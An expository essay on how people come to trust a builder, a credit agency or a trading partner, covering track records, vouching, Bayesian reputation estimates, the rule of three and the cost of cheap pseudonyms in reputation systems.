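# Trust from a track record and trust from vouching, and why each fails in new relations

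## Two grounds for trust, and what makes a relation new

To trust someone is to become vulnerable to harm they could do, in the expectation that they will not do it. This is roughly the definition in Frederiksen's (2017) encyclopedia entry *Trust*, which also reports that social theorists dispute whether trust is a calculation, a habit or a feeling. Whichever it is, people deciding whether to trust a particular person rely mainly on what they have seen that person do and what third parties tell them.

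A builder has two clients, Nina and Paul. Nina hired her four years ago to put in a kitchen. The builder finished on time, and when a pipe leaked a month later, she came back and fixed it for free. Paul has never met the builder, but he has a copy of her licence and a letter from a family whose bathroom she tiled.

Nina and Paul are *trusters*, the parties who rely on another, and the builder is the *trustee*, the party they rely on. Her *trustworthiness* is whether she is in fact competent to do the work and willing to do it properly. The clients have only beliefs about this, which can rate her too high or too low. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, makes the same distinction for people who give advice. A "reputational expert" is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not he is one. The political theorist Russell Hardin, whose work Frederiksen summarises, adds a distinction between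 trusting and entrusting. Paul may trust the builder for months, but he risks nothing until he entrusts her with the deposit.

Nina's belief rests on a *track record*, the observed history of how a trustee has acted when someone relied on her. Paul's rests on *vouching*, a third party's statement or guarantee that a trustee is reliable. His *vouchers* are the licensing board and the family with the bathroom. An auditor or a university that grants degrees would also be a voucher. *Reputation* combines track record and vouching. If Paul's neighbours tell him that the builder always finishes on time, they are passing on a track record, but he did not observe it and has to take their word. So a reputation can mislead him in two ways. The builder's past jobs may be a poor guide to his, and the neighbours may be mistaken, or biased because they are related to her.

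Neither ground proves that trust is warranted. Möllering (2005), in *Understanding Trust from the Perspective of Sociological Neoinstitutionalism*, follows the sociologist Georg Simmel in holding that all trust takes a "leap of faith" over what the truster cannot know, and that research that leaves out this leap is no longer about trust. This may well be right about what trust is, but it still matters how far the truster has to leap, and that depends greatly on the available evidence.

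### Zucker's three sources of trust

In 1986 the sociologist Lynne Zucker divided trust into three types that sociologists and management scholars still use. She defined trust as "a set of expectations shared by all those involved in an exchange", and distinguished the types by how people come to share those expectations. As Möllering summarizes them, process-based trust comes from past or expected exchanges between particular parties, which they know first-hand or by reputation. Characteristic-based trust comes from social similarity, such as a common family background or ethnicity. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures such as professions, associations, banks, bureaucracies and the law.

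The three kinds of trust differ most in how widely they apply. Process-based trust, as Frederiksen puts it, does not generalise well, and Nina's good experience with one builder gives her no reason to trust the next. Characteristic-based trust can extend to any stranger with the right characteristics, but it rests only on weak social conventions. Institution-based trust can extend to strangers in general, because the institution shapes what both sides expect before they meet.

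Zucker's types do not exactly match record and vouching. Process-based trust covers track record and also reputation, which is partly vouching. Institution-based trust includes vouching by formal bodies but is broader, since Möllering stresses that Zucker saw institutions as systems of rules and meanings more than as guarantors or enforcers. The builder's licence in Paul's case works in both ways. The board certifies that the builder passed its examination, and Paul knows what to expect from a licensed builder because licensed builders exist as a class.

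Characteristic-based trust falls outside both grounds. If Paul hires the builder because she grew up in his village, he has neither watched her work nor consulted anyone who has. People do behave this way. *Swift Neighbors and Persistent Strangers*, an experiment in four countries, compared exchanges among members of the same experimental group with exchanges among random participants, and found that cooperation fell as social distance grew. The experimenters set that distance themselves and the exchanges were otherwise identical, so distance alone caused the difference in trusting behaviour.

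Zucker argued that in the United States between 1840 and 1920, migration, mobility and distance weakened process-based and characteristic-based trust and so created a demand for institution-based trust. Presumably this happened because people who move leave behind those who have dealt with them, newcomers to a town from many places have fewer characteristics in common, and a seller several hundred miles away cannot watch how a buyer behaves. Frederiksen reports that Simmel had made a similar observation about modern life in general, that people now know a little about many others where they once knew a great deal about a few.

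The history of commercial credit gives some independent support. Until the middle of the nineteenth century credit was personal, according to the historian Josh Lauer, whose account appears in Bunk's *How Credit Reporting Agencies Got Their Power*. Then the country grew too large for this. New York wholesalers sold on credit to customers they knew, but eventually they could not know enough of their customers personally, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). Large European firms such as Baring Brothers paid full-time employees to travel the United States gathering information on would-be borrowers. Most American businesses could not afford that. Some New York wholesalers formed a Merchants Vigilance Association and hired one man to travel for all of them, but the effort did not last.

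Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist, found a cheaper way to assess people seeking credit. He had failed in the financial panic of 1837, as Bunk's *Rate the Room* relates, and in 1841 he opened the Mercantile Agency in New York. Its clerks wrote to attorneys and bankers, who reported on the solvency and character of people seeking credit. By 1861, according to the Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Mercantile Agency*, it had offices in eighteen American cities. The agency collected what local people already knew and sold it to merchants who had no other access to it, turning reputation into an institution.

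This supports Zucker on distance. It offers much less support for the rest of her claim, since immigration and a loss of social similarity play no part in the story, and Tappan opened his business at the very start of her period, before most of the change she had in mind. Historians also disagree about whether trust was scarce at all. *Selling Trust in the Oyster Cellars of Antebellum America* describes the decades before the Civil War as a time when people were learning new ways to trust in business, in politics and at home, and rejects the view that it was an age of deceit and suspicion. The two views are compatible if Zucker's decline concerns the older sources of trust and not the total amount of it.

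People now routinely rely on strangers. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, lists some of those whom modern households entrust with what they value, including day-care workers, nursing homes, stockbrokers, mechanics and dry cleaners. She argues partly against the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who held that personal relations are the main source of trust in economic life. Shapiro grants that shared social ties may be enough to support trust but denies that trust requires them. She also sees a problem: the bodies that guard such trust must themselves be trusted, so when Paul relies on the licence, he also relies on the board.

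### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Zucker asked where trust comes from, while Goldman, a philosopher, asked what could justify it. Suppose the builder tells Paul that the wall between his two front rooms can come out, and a rival tells him that it holds up the floor above. Paul knows nothing about walls, so he is in the position of Goldman's "novice", who must decide which of two supposed experts to believe and either has no opinion of his own on the subject or isn't confident enough in his opinion to use it.

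Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a hearer may accept what a speaker says without evidence about the speaker, unless the hearer has a reason for doubt. Goldman leaves open whether they are right, because the principle does not help Paul, who faces two contradictory claims and cannot accept both. Paul needs evidence about the people making the claims. Goldman names five sources of such evidence but does not claim that the list is complete.

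| Source of evidence | What Paul would look at | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments for their own views and against their rivals' | How each builder answers the other's points | Neither |
| Agreement from other experts | Which of the two a third and a fourth builder side with | Vouching (for the claim) |
| Appraisals of the experts by "meta-experts", including credentials | Licences, diplomas, ratings | Vouching (for the person) |
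| The experts' interests and biases | Whether either builder earns more if the wall stays | Neither |
| The experts' past track records | Earlier walls each removed, and whether the floors above held | Track record |

The two vouching entries, credentials and agreement among experts, overlap because Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement. He assumes that authorities certify a trainee when she has mastered the methods and knows the facts that they themselves regard as fundamental. A builder's licence is therefore about as reliable as the board's own understanding of building. Agreement among experts has a similar limit, since another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert reached the view at least partly independently. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. They also support vouching, because people who have shown their competence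 through results can then train and assess others.

Arguments and interests fit neither ground. When Paul listens to the builders debate, he is watching them perform, which resembles a very short track record, but of debating rather than building. Goldman accepts that a speaker who can rebut every point her rival makes probably knows more, but warns that quick, smooth answers may reflect only practice at answering.

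Evidence about interests gives Paul a reason to discount his other evidence. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not by itself show that anyone lied, and Goldman argues that interests can distort sincere opinions too. The same discount applies to people who vouch for someone, so Paul should want to know whether the family with the bathroom got a lower price for writing the letter.

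### Four ways for a relation to be new

A relation is *new* when the truster has no experience of the trustee in the matter at hand, so even old acquaintances can have a new relation. A relation can be new in four ways, and these take away different amounts of evidence.

A relation is most obviously new when the partner is new. Paul has never dealt with the builder, although she has been working for twenty years. Other people have the experience with her that would help him, but it is hard for him to get it in a form he can believe. Tappan's agency sold a solution to this problem.

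A new task can make a relation new even for Nina. If she asks the same builder to rewire the house, she knows the builder well but knows nothing about her electrical work. Hardin complained that theorists speak of trust too generally, because trust always has the form, in Frederiksen's rendering, "A trusts B in regards to X". Both a track record and a voucher's endorsement have a *scope*, meaning the tasks, stakes and conditions to which they apply. Some of what Nina saw probably carries over to the new task, and willingness seems to carry over more easily than competence. A builder who came back unasked to fix a leak is likely to be as conscientious about cables, but her skill with cabinets is poor evidence that she can wire a fuse box.

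Then the stakes can rise while the partner and the task stay the same. The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet, and his condition for a good one, which Frederiksen gives in words, is simple to write down. Let p be the probability that the trustee proves trustworthy, G what the truster gains if she does, and L what the truster loses if she does not. Trust is then worthwhile when

p / (1 − p) > L / G.

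Nina needs p above one half if she could lose as much as she could gain, and above 0.9 if she could lose nine times as much. So the same record may justify hiring the builder for a kitchen but not for a whole house. The probability may also be lower for the house, because a larger deposit is a larger temptation. Coleman held that trusters should estimate trustworthiness largely from what the trustee has to gain and lose. His critics reply that people rarely calculate like this and mostly use rules of thumb. That is a fair objection to the inequality as a description of how people think, but Nina still needs a higher probability when she has more to lose relative to what she could gain.

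The last possibility is a new kind of trustee that nobody has experience with. The Mercantile Agency was close to this in 1841. It became the world's first successful large-scale credit-reporting agency, so the wholesalers Tappan approached could not ask earlier subscribers how such agencies usually turned out.

A new kind of trustee is the hardest case, because it has no track record and vouchers have no experience with others of its kind. Paul can ask Nina about the builder. For her wiring, Nina can find an electricians' board that has examined thousands of electricians and heard the complaints about those who failed in practice. For a larger job, she can consult people who have had whole houses built. No one has comparable experience with a new kind of trustee, so a would-be voucher is hardly better off than the truster. He can inspect and test the trustee, but he has never seen how trustees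 that pass his test go on to behave. Goldman's certifiers compare a trainee with methods that their field already regards as fundamental, but here that field does not yet exist. Organization Studies' *Call for Submissions* (2022) for an issue on trust describes the general problem: trust matters more when uncertainty is high, but high uncertainty also makes trust hard to produce, since the truster cannot predict how trustworthy the other party will be.

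Few trustees are entirely new. Tappan's correspondents were lawyers and bankers, familiar figures in any town, and Baring's travelling employees had already done similar work for a single firm. A cautious wholesaler could reason from those cases to the agency. His reasoning was good only to the extent that the agency resembled them in the ways that mattered, and he could not be sure it did until merchants had relied on the agency for some years.

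## How a track record supports trust

Nina has two reasons to hire her builder again. The kitchen is evidence that the builder is competent and keeps her word. The builder would also lose future work from Nina by cheating her. A track record is therefore both evidence of what the trustee is like and an asset that the trustee can lose. Either can exist without the other. A builder who retires next month has no future work to lose, but her record is still evidence of her skill. A builder who gets half her income from one client has a strong reason to treat that client well, even if the client has seen only one of her jobs.

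### Estimating reliability from a record

Suppose that every job either succeeds or fails, and let p be the probability that it succeeds. Nina does not know p, but she can draw a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is high where she thinks p probably lies. Statisticians often take this curve from a family called the Beta distributions. Its height at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹,

where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape, and its average is a / (a + b).

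The builder then completes some jobs, of which s succeed and f fail. For any given p, the probability of that sequence is pˢ × (1 − p)ᶠ. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, Nina multiplies her curve by this probability. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the new curve is another Beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. Her estimate of the builder's reliability is now

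(a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

In practice, Nina only has to count. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that the starting values are equivalent to an earlier record. Nina reasons as if she had already watched *a* + *b* jobs, of which *a* succeeded.

If Nina starts out thinking that every value of p is equally likely, her curve is flat, and a and b both equal 1. Her estimate is one half before she has seen any work, and 101/102, or about 99%, after 100 clean jobs. It never reaches 100%, because the imaginary failure she started with stays in the count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) used the same arithmetic in *The Beta Reputation System* to rate traders on the internet. In their example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10.

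The estimate alone does not show how much evidence supports it. One success and one failure give an estimate of 0.5, and so do a hundred of each. One more failure lowers the estimate to 0.4 after the short record, but only to 0.498 after the long one.

Nina can put her estimate into Coleman's condition for a worthwhile bet, p / (1 − p) > L / G. The left side becomes (a + s) / (b + f). If she starts with a = b = 1, one clean job makes this 2, so she can reasonably risk up to twice what she stands to gain. After 100 clean jobs, she can risk up to 101 times what she stands to gain, provided the next job is like the others.

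Real jobs are rarely complete successes or complete failures. Nina's kitchen was on time, but a pipe leaked. Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split one job between the two counts. If Nina scores the kitchen as 0.8 of a success and 0.2 of a failure, her estimate is 1.8/3, or 0.60, instead of the 0.67 a perfect kitchen would have given. They also let raters give valuable transactions more weight, so that many trivial sales don't dominate the rating. Still, a score leaves out a lot. Nina probably remembers best that the builder came back and fixed the pipe for free, which is good evidence of willingness that the 0.60 does not reflect.

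The starting values hardly matter when the record is long and mixed, but they matter a great deal when it is short or spotless. After 100 clean jobs, a flat start gives an expected failure rate of about 1%. Setting a and b both to one half, which statisticians also commonly regard as neutral, gives about 0.5%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that such starts are not really neutral for short or spotless records. They add that a symmetric curve gives even odds that the failure rate is above one half, which nobody would believe of many trustees.

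Winkler and colleagues use a hypothetical drug to show how prior knowledge changes an estimate of risk. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, which causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. If every level of risk is treated as equally likely beforehand, these results give a 95% probability that the new agent's risk is below about 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead start with the old agent's risk as their estimate and a 95% belief that the new agent's risk is less than five times that. This is equivalent to having already seen 28 patients with 0.042 reactions among them. After the same 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022%, with a 95% probability that it is below 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% limit.

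Most of that improvement comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. Someone who doubts the resemblance has no reason to accept the lower figure, and 167 clean cases are too few to settle the disagreement. Similarly, before a builder first works for her, Nina could base her assumptions on what she knows of builders in general or on what someone vouching for this one has told her.

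### What a clean record leaves open

Someone with a spotless record may still be prone to failure, though people tend to read such a record as proof of safety. Suppose a builder has a 3% chance of botching each job. The probability that she completes 100 jobs without a failure is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so about one in twenty such builders would have a perfect record after 100 jobs. In general, if q is the failure rate, the probability of n clean jobs in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

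| Clean jobs in a row | Estimated reliability from a flat start | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 91.7% | 26% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 99.997% | 0.01% |

(The approximation is poor for very short records, so the first two bounds come from the exact formula.)

A record of 100 clean jobs cannot rule out a failure rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a trustee needs about 30,000 clean trials, which would take a builder who finishes 20 jobs a year 1,500 years. If she fails once along the way, she needs about 47,000 trials. This limitation hardly matters for kitchens, where a 3% risk is tolerable, but it matters a lot when a single failure can kill someone.

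Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for surgeons. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The article recommends the formula for series of more than 30 patients and reminds surgeons that a complication they have not yet seen may still occur.

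Drug researchers use the rule to plan studies. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, aimed for 1,250 patients. If none of them developed liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases, since some emergency patients develop liver trouble whatever painkiller they receive, so they added a comparison group of similar size who had not taken the drug. Nina has the same problem when something goes wrong in an old house, because some pipes would have burst whoever did the work.

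People who treat the upper bound as an estimate of the failure rate can greatly overstate that rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for assigning frequencies to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug is on sale, but this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Overstating a failure rate can do harm, as a case from the family of Smith, who co-wrote the contrast-agent example, shows. His newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as the actual rate, Winkler and colleagues calculated a chance of only about 2% that Casey had the disorder. Their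 best estimate of the false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000, which made the chance about 5%. A doctor who assumed the worst about the test would therefore have taken a real warning less seriously. For a single decision, Nina should use her estimate of p. She can use the upper bound to see how bad the trustee could be without the record having revealed it.

Both the estimate and the bound assume that the trials are independent and alike. Independence fails when many jobs share a cause of failure. Suppose the builder tiled 100 bathrooms using five batches of adhesive, and a bad batch fails after six years. For this kind of failure, her record has only five trials, which leave an upper bound of about 45% if all are clean. If the bathrooms are only three years old, she has no record yet for this kind of failure.

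The trials are not alike if the trustee changes. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, note that many researchers regard the Beta model's assumption of one fixed p as a serious limitation. A common remedy is to discount older evidence. Suppose each new job halves the weight of every earlier one. Starting from a flat prior, five successes then give an estimate of about 0.75, compared with 0.86 without discounting. If the next job fails, the discounted estimate falls to about 0.5 and the undiscounted one to 0.75.

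Discounting makes the truster quicker to notice a decline, but it also limits how much a long record can count. If each new job reduces the weight of earlier ones by 10%, even an endless record counts for no more than ten undiscounted jobs. ElSalamouny and colleagues found no established method for choosing the discount. Nina would have to guess how quickly builders change, and if her builder doesn't change at all, discounting throws away good evidence.

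### How a layperson can check an expert's record

Nina can see whether her kitchen works. Laypeople can sometimes check an expert's judgements too, although these seem harder to score without knowing the subject. Goldman argues that whether a layperson can assess a claim can depend on when they consider it. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone outside there will be able to tell. If a person repeatedly makes predictions like this and they turn out to be true, laypeople can infer that she knows something they do not, even if they don't know how she does it.

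The same reasoning covers repairs and medicine. Few people know how to fix a faulty air conditioner, but anyone can tell when the room is cool again. Goldman adds that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. This comparison matters because most colds go away without treatment.

A good record might also be due to luck. If a thousand people guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about one will get all ten right. Goldman replies that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor must choose among tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not. Someone guessing would be very unlikely to succeed at either task even once.

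The argument shows that laypeople can check experts in principle, but Goldman concedes that they can seldom do it when they need to. A juror who hears two expert witnesses disagree cannot leave the court to look up how often each has been right. Some claims also become checkable too late to help. Someone who had to choose an astronomer in 2000 could not wait to see who was right about the eclipse of 2130. Other claims never become checkable. If one builder warns Paul that his wall holds up the floor above and he leaves it alone, he will not find out whether she was right, though he would have if he had followed her rival's advice and taken the wall out.

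Access to records may not be enough either. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a community of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round and updated her beliefs, some with more error than others. Her track record, which everyone could see, was the average accuracy of her past predictions. When the scientists worked alone, those with the most accurate beliefs came to have the best records. When they also moved their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records, the community became less accurate, and the scientists whom others consulted most were much less likely to be the accurate ones.

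Huang's explanation is that some scientists had good early records by luck, and others copied their errors. Everyone then held similar beliefs and made similar predictions, so even long records could no longer be used to tell good scientists from bad ones. Making everyone wait 50 rounds before consulting anyone greatly improved accuracy. Letting half of the scientists choose their informants at random helped only a little, because some of them chose poor informants.

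This is a very simple model, and Huang notes that Bruner and Holman reached more optimistic results with one in which agents slowly learn whom to consult. The scientists in her model also shape one another's opinions, which a client judging a builder does not do. But the point about early luck still applies to Nina. A builder who succeeds on only 80% of her jobs has about a one-in-three chance of getting the first five right, so a town with many mediocre new builders will have quite a few with perfect short records.

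### What the trustee stands to lose

The builder's record provides information about her, and it also changes what she has to gain by cheating. Jøsang and Ismail cite the political scientist Robert Axelrod's phrase "shadow of the future", and argue that strangers trading online may find quick deception more attractive than cooperation if no system carries their records forward.

Suppose the builder could make an extra profit g by fitting cheap pipes in Nina's kitchen, and that Nina would find out and never hire her again. Let v be the builder's profit from each later job, and let d be the chance, after each job, that there will be another. The next job is then worth dv to her on average. The one after that happens only if the relation continues twice, so it is worth d²v, and so on. By cheating she gives up

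dv + d²v + d³v + … = dv / (1 − d).

Honesty therefore pays as long as

g ≤ dv / (1 − d).

With d = 0.9 and v = 1, the limit is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the builder has reason to resist any temptation worth up to nine jobs' profit. The limit rises steeply as the relation becomes more secure, from 1 when d is 0.5 to 99 when d is 0.99. If there will be no further job, the limit is zero, and the builder's self-interest gives Nina no protection.

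The condition is less reassuring when Nina might not find out. If Nina would discover the cheap pipes only one time in three, the builder risks only a third as much, and the limit in the example falls from 9 to 3. The builder is therefore more tempted to use cheap pipes behind a wall than to leave a cupboard door crooked. The value v also has to be what the builder would actually lose. If she can replace Nina the next day with an equally good client, v is close to zero however many jobs Nina might have offered. It is larger if Nina's neighbours would stop hiring the builder too, but they would be acting on Nina's word, so the deterrent would depend partly on vouching.

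A known end date causes more trouble. Suppose both women know that the tenth job will be the last. Nothing then deters the builder from cheating on it, so Nina will not offer it. That makes the ninth job the last, and the same reasoning rules out every job back to the first. This argument holds only if each woman is certain that the other is selfish and will reason the same way, and people who have worked together for years are seldom that certain. Still, a builder who has announced her retirement is probably a somewhat worse risk than her record suggests.

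A builder who badly wants Nina's future business may still be unable to fit a pipe properly, so Nina has to rely on the record as evidence of competence. The record is more ambiguous about willingness, because a conscientious builder and a purely selfish one would both have behaved well on every job where cheating was unprofitable. If all 100 of the builder's clean jobs were like that, Nina has learned that the builder can do the work and responds sensibly to incentives, but little about how the builder would behave if a much larger deposit made cheating profitable.

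This is perhaps the strongest argument for Coleman's view that trusters should look mainly at what the trustee has to gain and lose. But the record is still useful, because the condition assumes that the builder thinks ahead, and some people cheat even when they lose more than they gain by it. A long clean record is good evidence that she isn't one of them. Nina also doesn't usually know g, v or d accurately, but she does know how her kitchen turned out.

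### How far a record reaches

A record that Nina has observed herself can be very detailed. She knows whether the builder returned calls, and how the builder explained a delay and dealt with the leak. Such a record is also hard for anyone else to dispute. A rival may call the builder careless, but Nina saw what happened and does not need to ask whether an informant is honest or well placed to know.

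Much of this is lost when she tries to pass the record on. Jøsang and Ismail treat a rating as the view of the person who gave it and hold that a trustee has no objective reputation apart from such views. If Nina cares about tidiness and Paul about price, they could reasonably score the same kitchen differently. Jøsang and Ismail combine ratings by adding up the successes and failures, but the total is misleading if some ratings are not independent. For example, if Nina's sister rates the kitchen after hearing Nina describe it, the total counts one job twice.

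Nor does the record cover the builder's new apprentice, except to the extent that she supervises his work.

The evidence from the builder's record weakens quickly as questions about her work become more specific. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups, such as patients of different ages and sexes, as well as to whole records. Suppose 40 of the builder's 100 clean jobs were bathrooms. The upper bound on her failure rate is 3% for her usual mix of jobs but about 7.5% for bathrooms. If none of the 100 jobs was a rewiring, the rule sets no upper bound on her failure rate for rewiring.

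## Why a track record fails in a new relation

When Paul first considers the builder, he has none of her jobs to count, so his estimate of her reliability is what he assumed before he met her. If builders can change their names, an unknown name is a worse risk than the average builder, because cheats change names so often.

Suppose a town has 1,000 builders, of whom 50 are cheats. Each cheat closes her firm at the end of the year, when the complaints come in, and opens another under a new name. In the same year, 100 honest builders retire and 100 honest beginners replace them. Cheats hold 50 of the year's 150 new names, or a third, although they make up only 5% of builders. The 850 older names all belong to honest people. If Paul picks a builder with a new name, p is two thirds, so under Coleman's condition he should hire her only if he stands to lose less than twice what he stands to gain.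 For a builder picked at random from the whole town, the limit would be 19 times. The honest beginners face the lower limit through no fault of their own, and it will apply to them until someone hires them.

The example assumes that the number of cheats stays the same however clients behave. In practice, if clients readily hired builders with new names, more builders would probably find it worthwhile to cheat and start again.

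### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation can survive when anyone can take a new name for free, as people could on the auction sites and forums of the early internet. In their model, many players meet in random pairs once per period and play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs, with the row player's first.

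| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1, whatever her partner does, and lowers her partner's by 2. Each defection therefore lowers the pair's total by 1. The average payoff is 1 per period if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects.

At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive, so the average stay is 1/α periods. Everyone can see how each name has behaved, but not who is behind the name.

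When names are fixed, full cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by deviating alone. The players need only follow a mild rule, which is to cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, except someone who broke the rule in the last period. A player who defects gains 1 at once. With probability 1 − α she is still there next period, when her new partner defects against her and she loses 2. She gains nothing overall by defecting as long as 2(1 − α) is at least 1, so the rule works if players stay for two periods or more on average. If players have a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what they intended, the average payoff is still at least 1 − 2ε.

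This rule fails when players can change names freely. A player can defect, take a new name and find partners who cooperate with her because they think she has just arrived. Since every player can do this, cooperation collapses. In theory, a much harsher rule can restore it. If anyone ever defects, everyone defects from then on. Changing names doesn't help a defector avoid this punishment, because it applies to every name. But a single mistake or a single malicious player then ends cooperation for good. Stopping the punishment after a few periods doesn't help in a large group. If 10,000 players each make a mistake once in 1,000 periods, there are about ten mistakes in every period, and the group is almost always punishing someone's error.

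The arrangement that does survive disadvantages newcomers. Veterans cooperate with each other, and so do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran defects with some probability r. If a player breaks these rules, everyone defects against her old name, so she has to come back as a newcomer and face the same treatment again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues" and give examples from outside the model. Sellers on eBay might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but they sent goods to a veteran at once. When people traded playing cards online, the one without a reputation had to send her card first and hope that the other would reciprocate.

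The dues have to be just large enough to outweigh the gain of 1 from cheating. Suppose a veteran cheats and returns as a newcomer. If she meets a veteran who defects, she loses 2. If she meets another newcomer, she loses the 1 that she could have taken from him as a veteran. Leaving mistakes aside, a fraction 1 − α of the players are veterans, so in a period when veterans collect dues she loses 2(1 − α) + α = 2 − α on average. She is still in the game with probability 1 − α. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

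1 = (1 − α) × r × (2 − α), or r = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

A newcomer meets a veteran with probability 1 − α and then loses 2 with probability r, so she loses 2/(2 − α) on average in her first period. As a veteran, she collects dues from others and recovers half of that loss over an average stay, which leaves her with a net loss of 1/(2 − α).

| Average stay, in periods | Chance that a veteran defects against a newcomer | Newcomer's loss in her first period | Net loss over her whole stay | Share of full cooperation lost |
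|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 1.01 | 0.51 | 1% |
| 10 | 58% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 5% |
| 4 | 76% | 1.14 | 0.57 | 14% |

Full cooperation would earn a newcomer 1 in her first period, but on average she earns slightly less than nothing. The net loss is about half a period's earnings however long people stay, so it matters little in a settled community but a great deal where most people stay only briefly.

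Friedman and Resnick then prove that no other arrangement does substantially better. Without mistakes, the dues-paying equilibrium yields an average payoff of 1 − α/(2 − α). No equilibrium reaches any given payoff above that once mistakes are rare enough and the group is so large that many still happen in every period. The proof covers groups in which fewer than 30% of the players leave each period.

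In the proof, veterans must expect to do better than newcomers by enough that nobody wants to cheat and come back under a new name. This gap has to exist in ordinary periods, not only in those that follow a defection. Punishing newcomers only after a defection would spare most genuine newcomers, but it would not deter cheating, because in a large group where mistakes happen all the time, one more defection hardly changes how newcomers fare in the next period.

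The other idea is that dues, in which veterans defect against newcomers, are the least wasteful way to create that gap. Every defection wastes 1 in total, whoever commits it. When a veteran defects against a newcomer, the newcomers lose 2 and the veterans gain 1, which widens the gap more than any other defection. If one newcomer defects against another, the newcomers lose only 1 between them, and the veterans gain nothing. Defections against veterans narrow the gap. The dues-paying equilibrium also involves no more dues than necessary. Friedman and Resnick add that letting newcomers start with low stakes would waste more than dues do, since it holds newcomers back without giving the veterans anything.

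This result depends on the model's assumption that all ordinary players are selfish. In the model, reputation only gives them a reason to behave, so a clean record is never evidence that someone is honest or skilled. Real newcomers include many people who would not cheat even if they could get away with it, so trusting newcomers should bring better results than the model implies.

A laboratory experiment supports both the model's main prediction and this reservation. Wibral (2025), in *Identity changes and the efficiency of reputation systems*, compared two markets that differed in whether sellers could erase their ratings and start again. When sellers could do so, they were less trustworthy and buyers trusted less, with new sellers trusted least. But buyers who trusted still made money on average, and Wibral found signs that sellers behaved better than they would have with no reputation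 system. The option to start again seems to weaken sellers' incentive to be honest but not remove it.

### New tasks and larger sums

Nina wants to judge whether the builder can rewire a house, but his long record covers only kitchens. She could count each kitchen as some fraction w of a rewiring job, much as Winkler and colleagues counted experience with the old contrast agent towards the new one. If w is one half, 100 clean kitchens count as 50 clean rewirings, and her estimate from a flat start is 51/52, or 98%. If w is one twentieth, they count as five, and the estimate is 6/7, or 86%. If w is zero, the estimate is 50%. More kitchens would not help her choose between these values of w. She would need to know how other builders with good kitchen records did at rewiring.

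Larger sums mainly cast doubt on honesty. If each job earns the builder 1 and her future work for Nina is worth 9, as in the earlier example, she has reason to resist any temptation worth less than 9. Suppose cheap pipes would save her 2 on a kitchen, but she fits good ones every time. Nina then asks her to rebuild the whole house and pays a deposit worth 20. If the builder disappears with it, she gains 20 and loses the 9. A purely selfish builder would have been honest on every kitchen and would cheat now, although neither her character nor her prospects with Nina had changed.

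Fixed names do not remove this danger. In Friedman and Resnick's model with fixed names and an average stay of ten periods, a player who defects gains 1 and can expect to lose 1.8. If defecting on a single deal gained her 5, she would do it under her own name and accept the punishment.

The problem is a jump in stakes, rather than high stakes themselves. If Nina kept commissioning houses, the builder's profit from each future job would also be much larger, so the limit would rise along with the temptation. The builder is most likely to cheat on a large job when she doesn't expect another like it, such as the only house Nina will ever rebuild.

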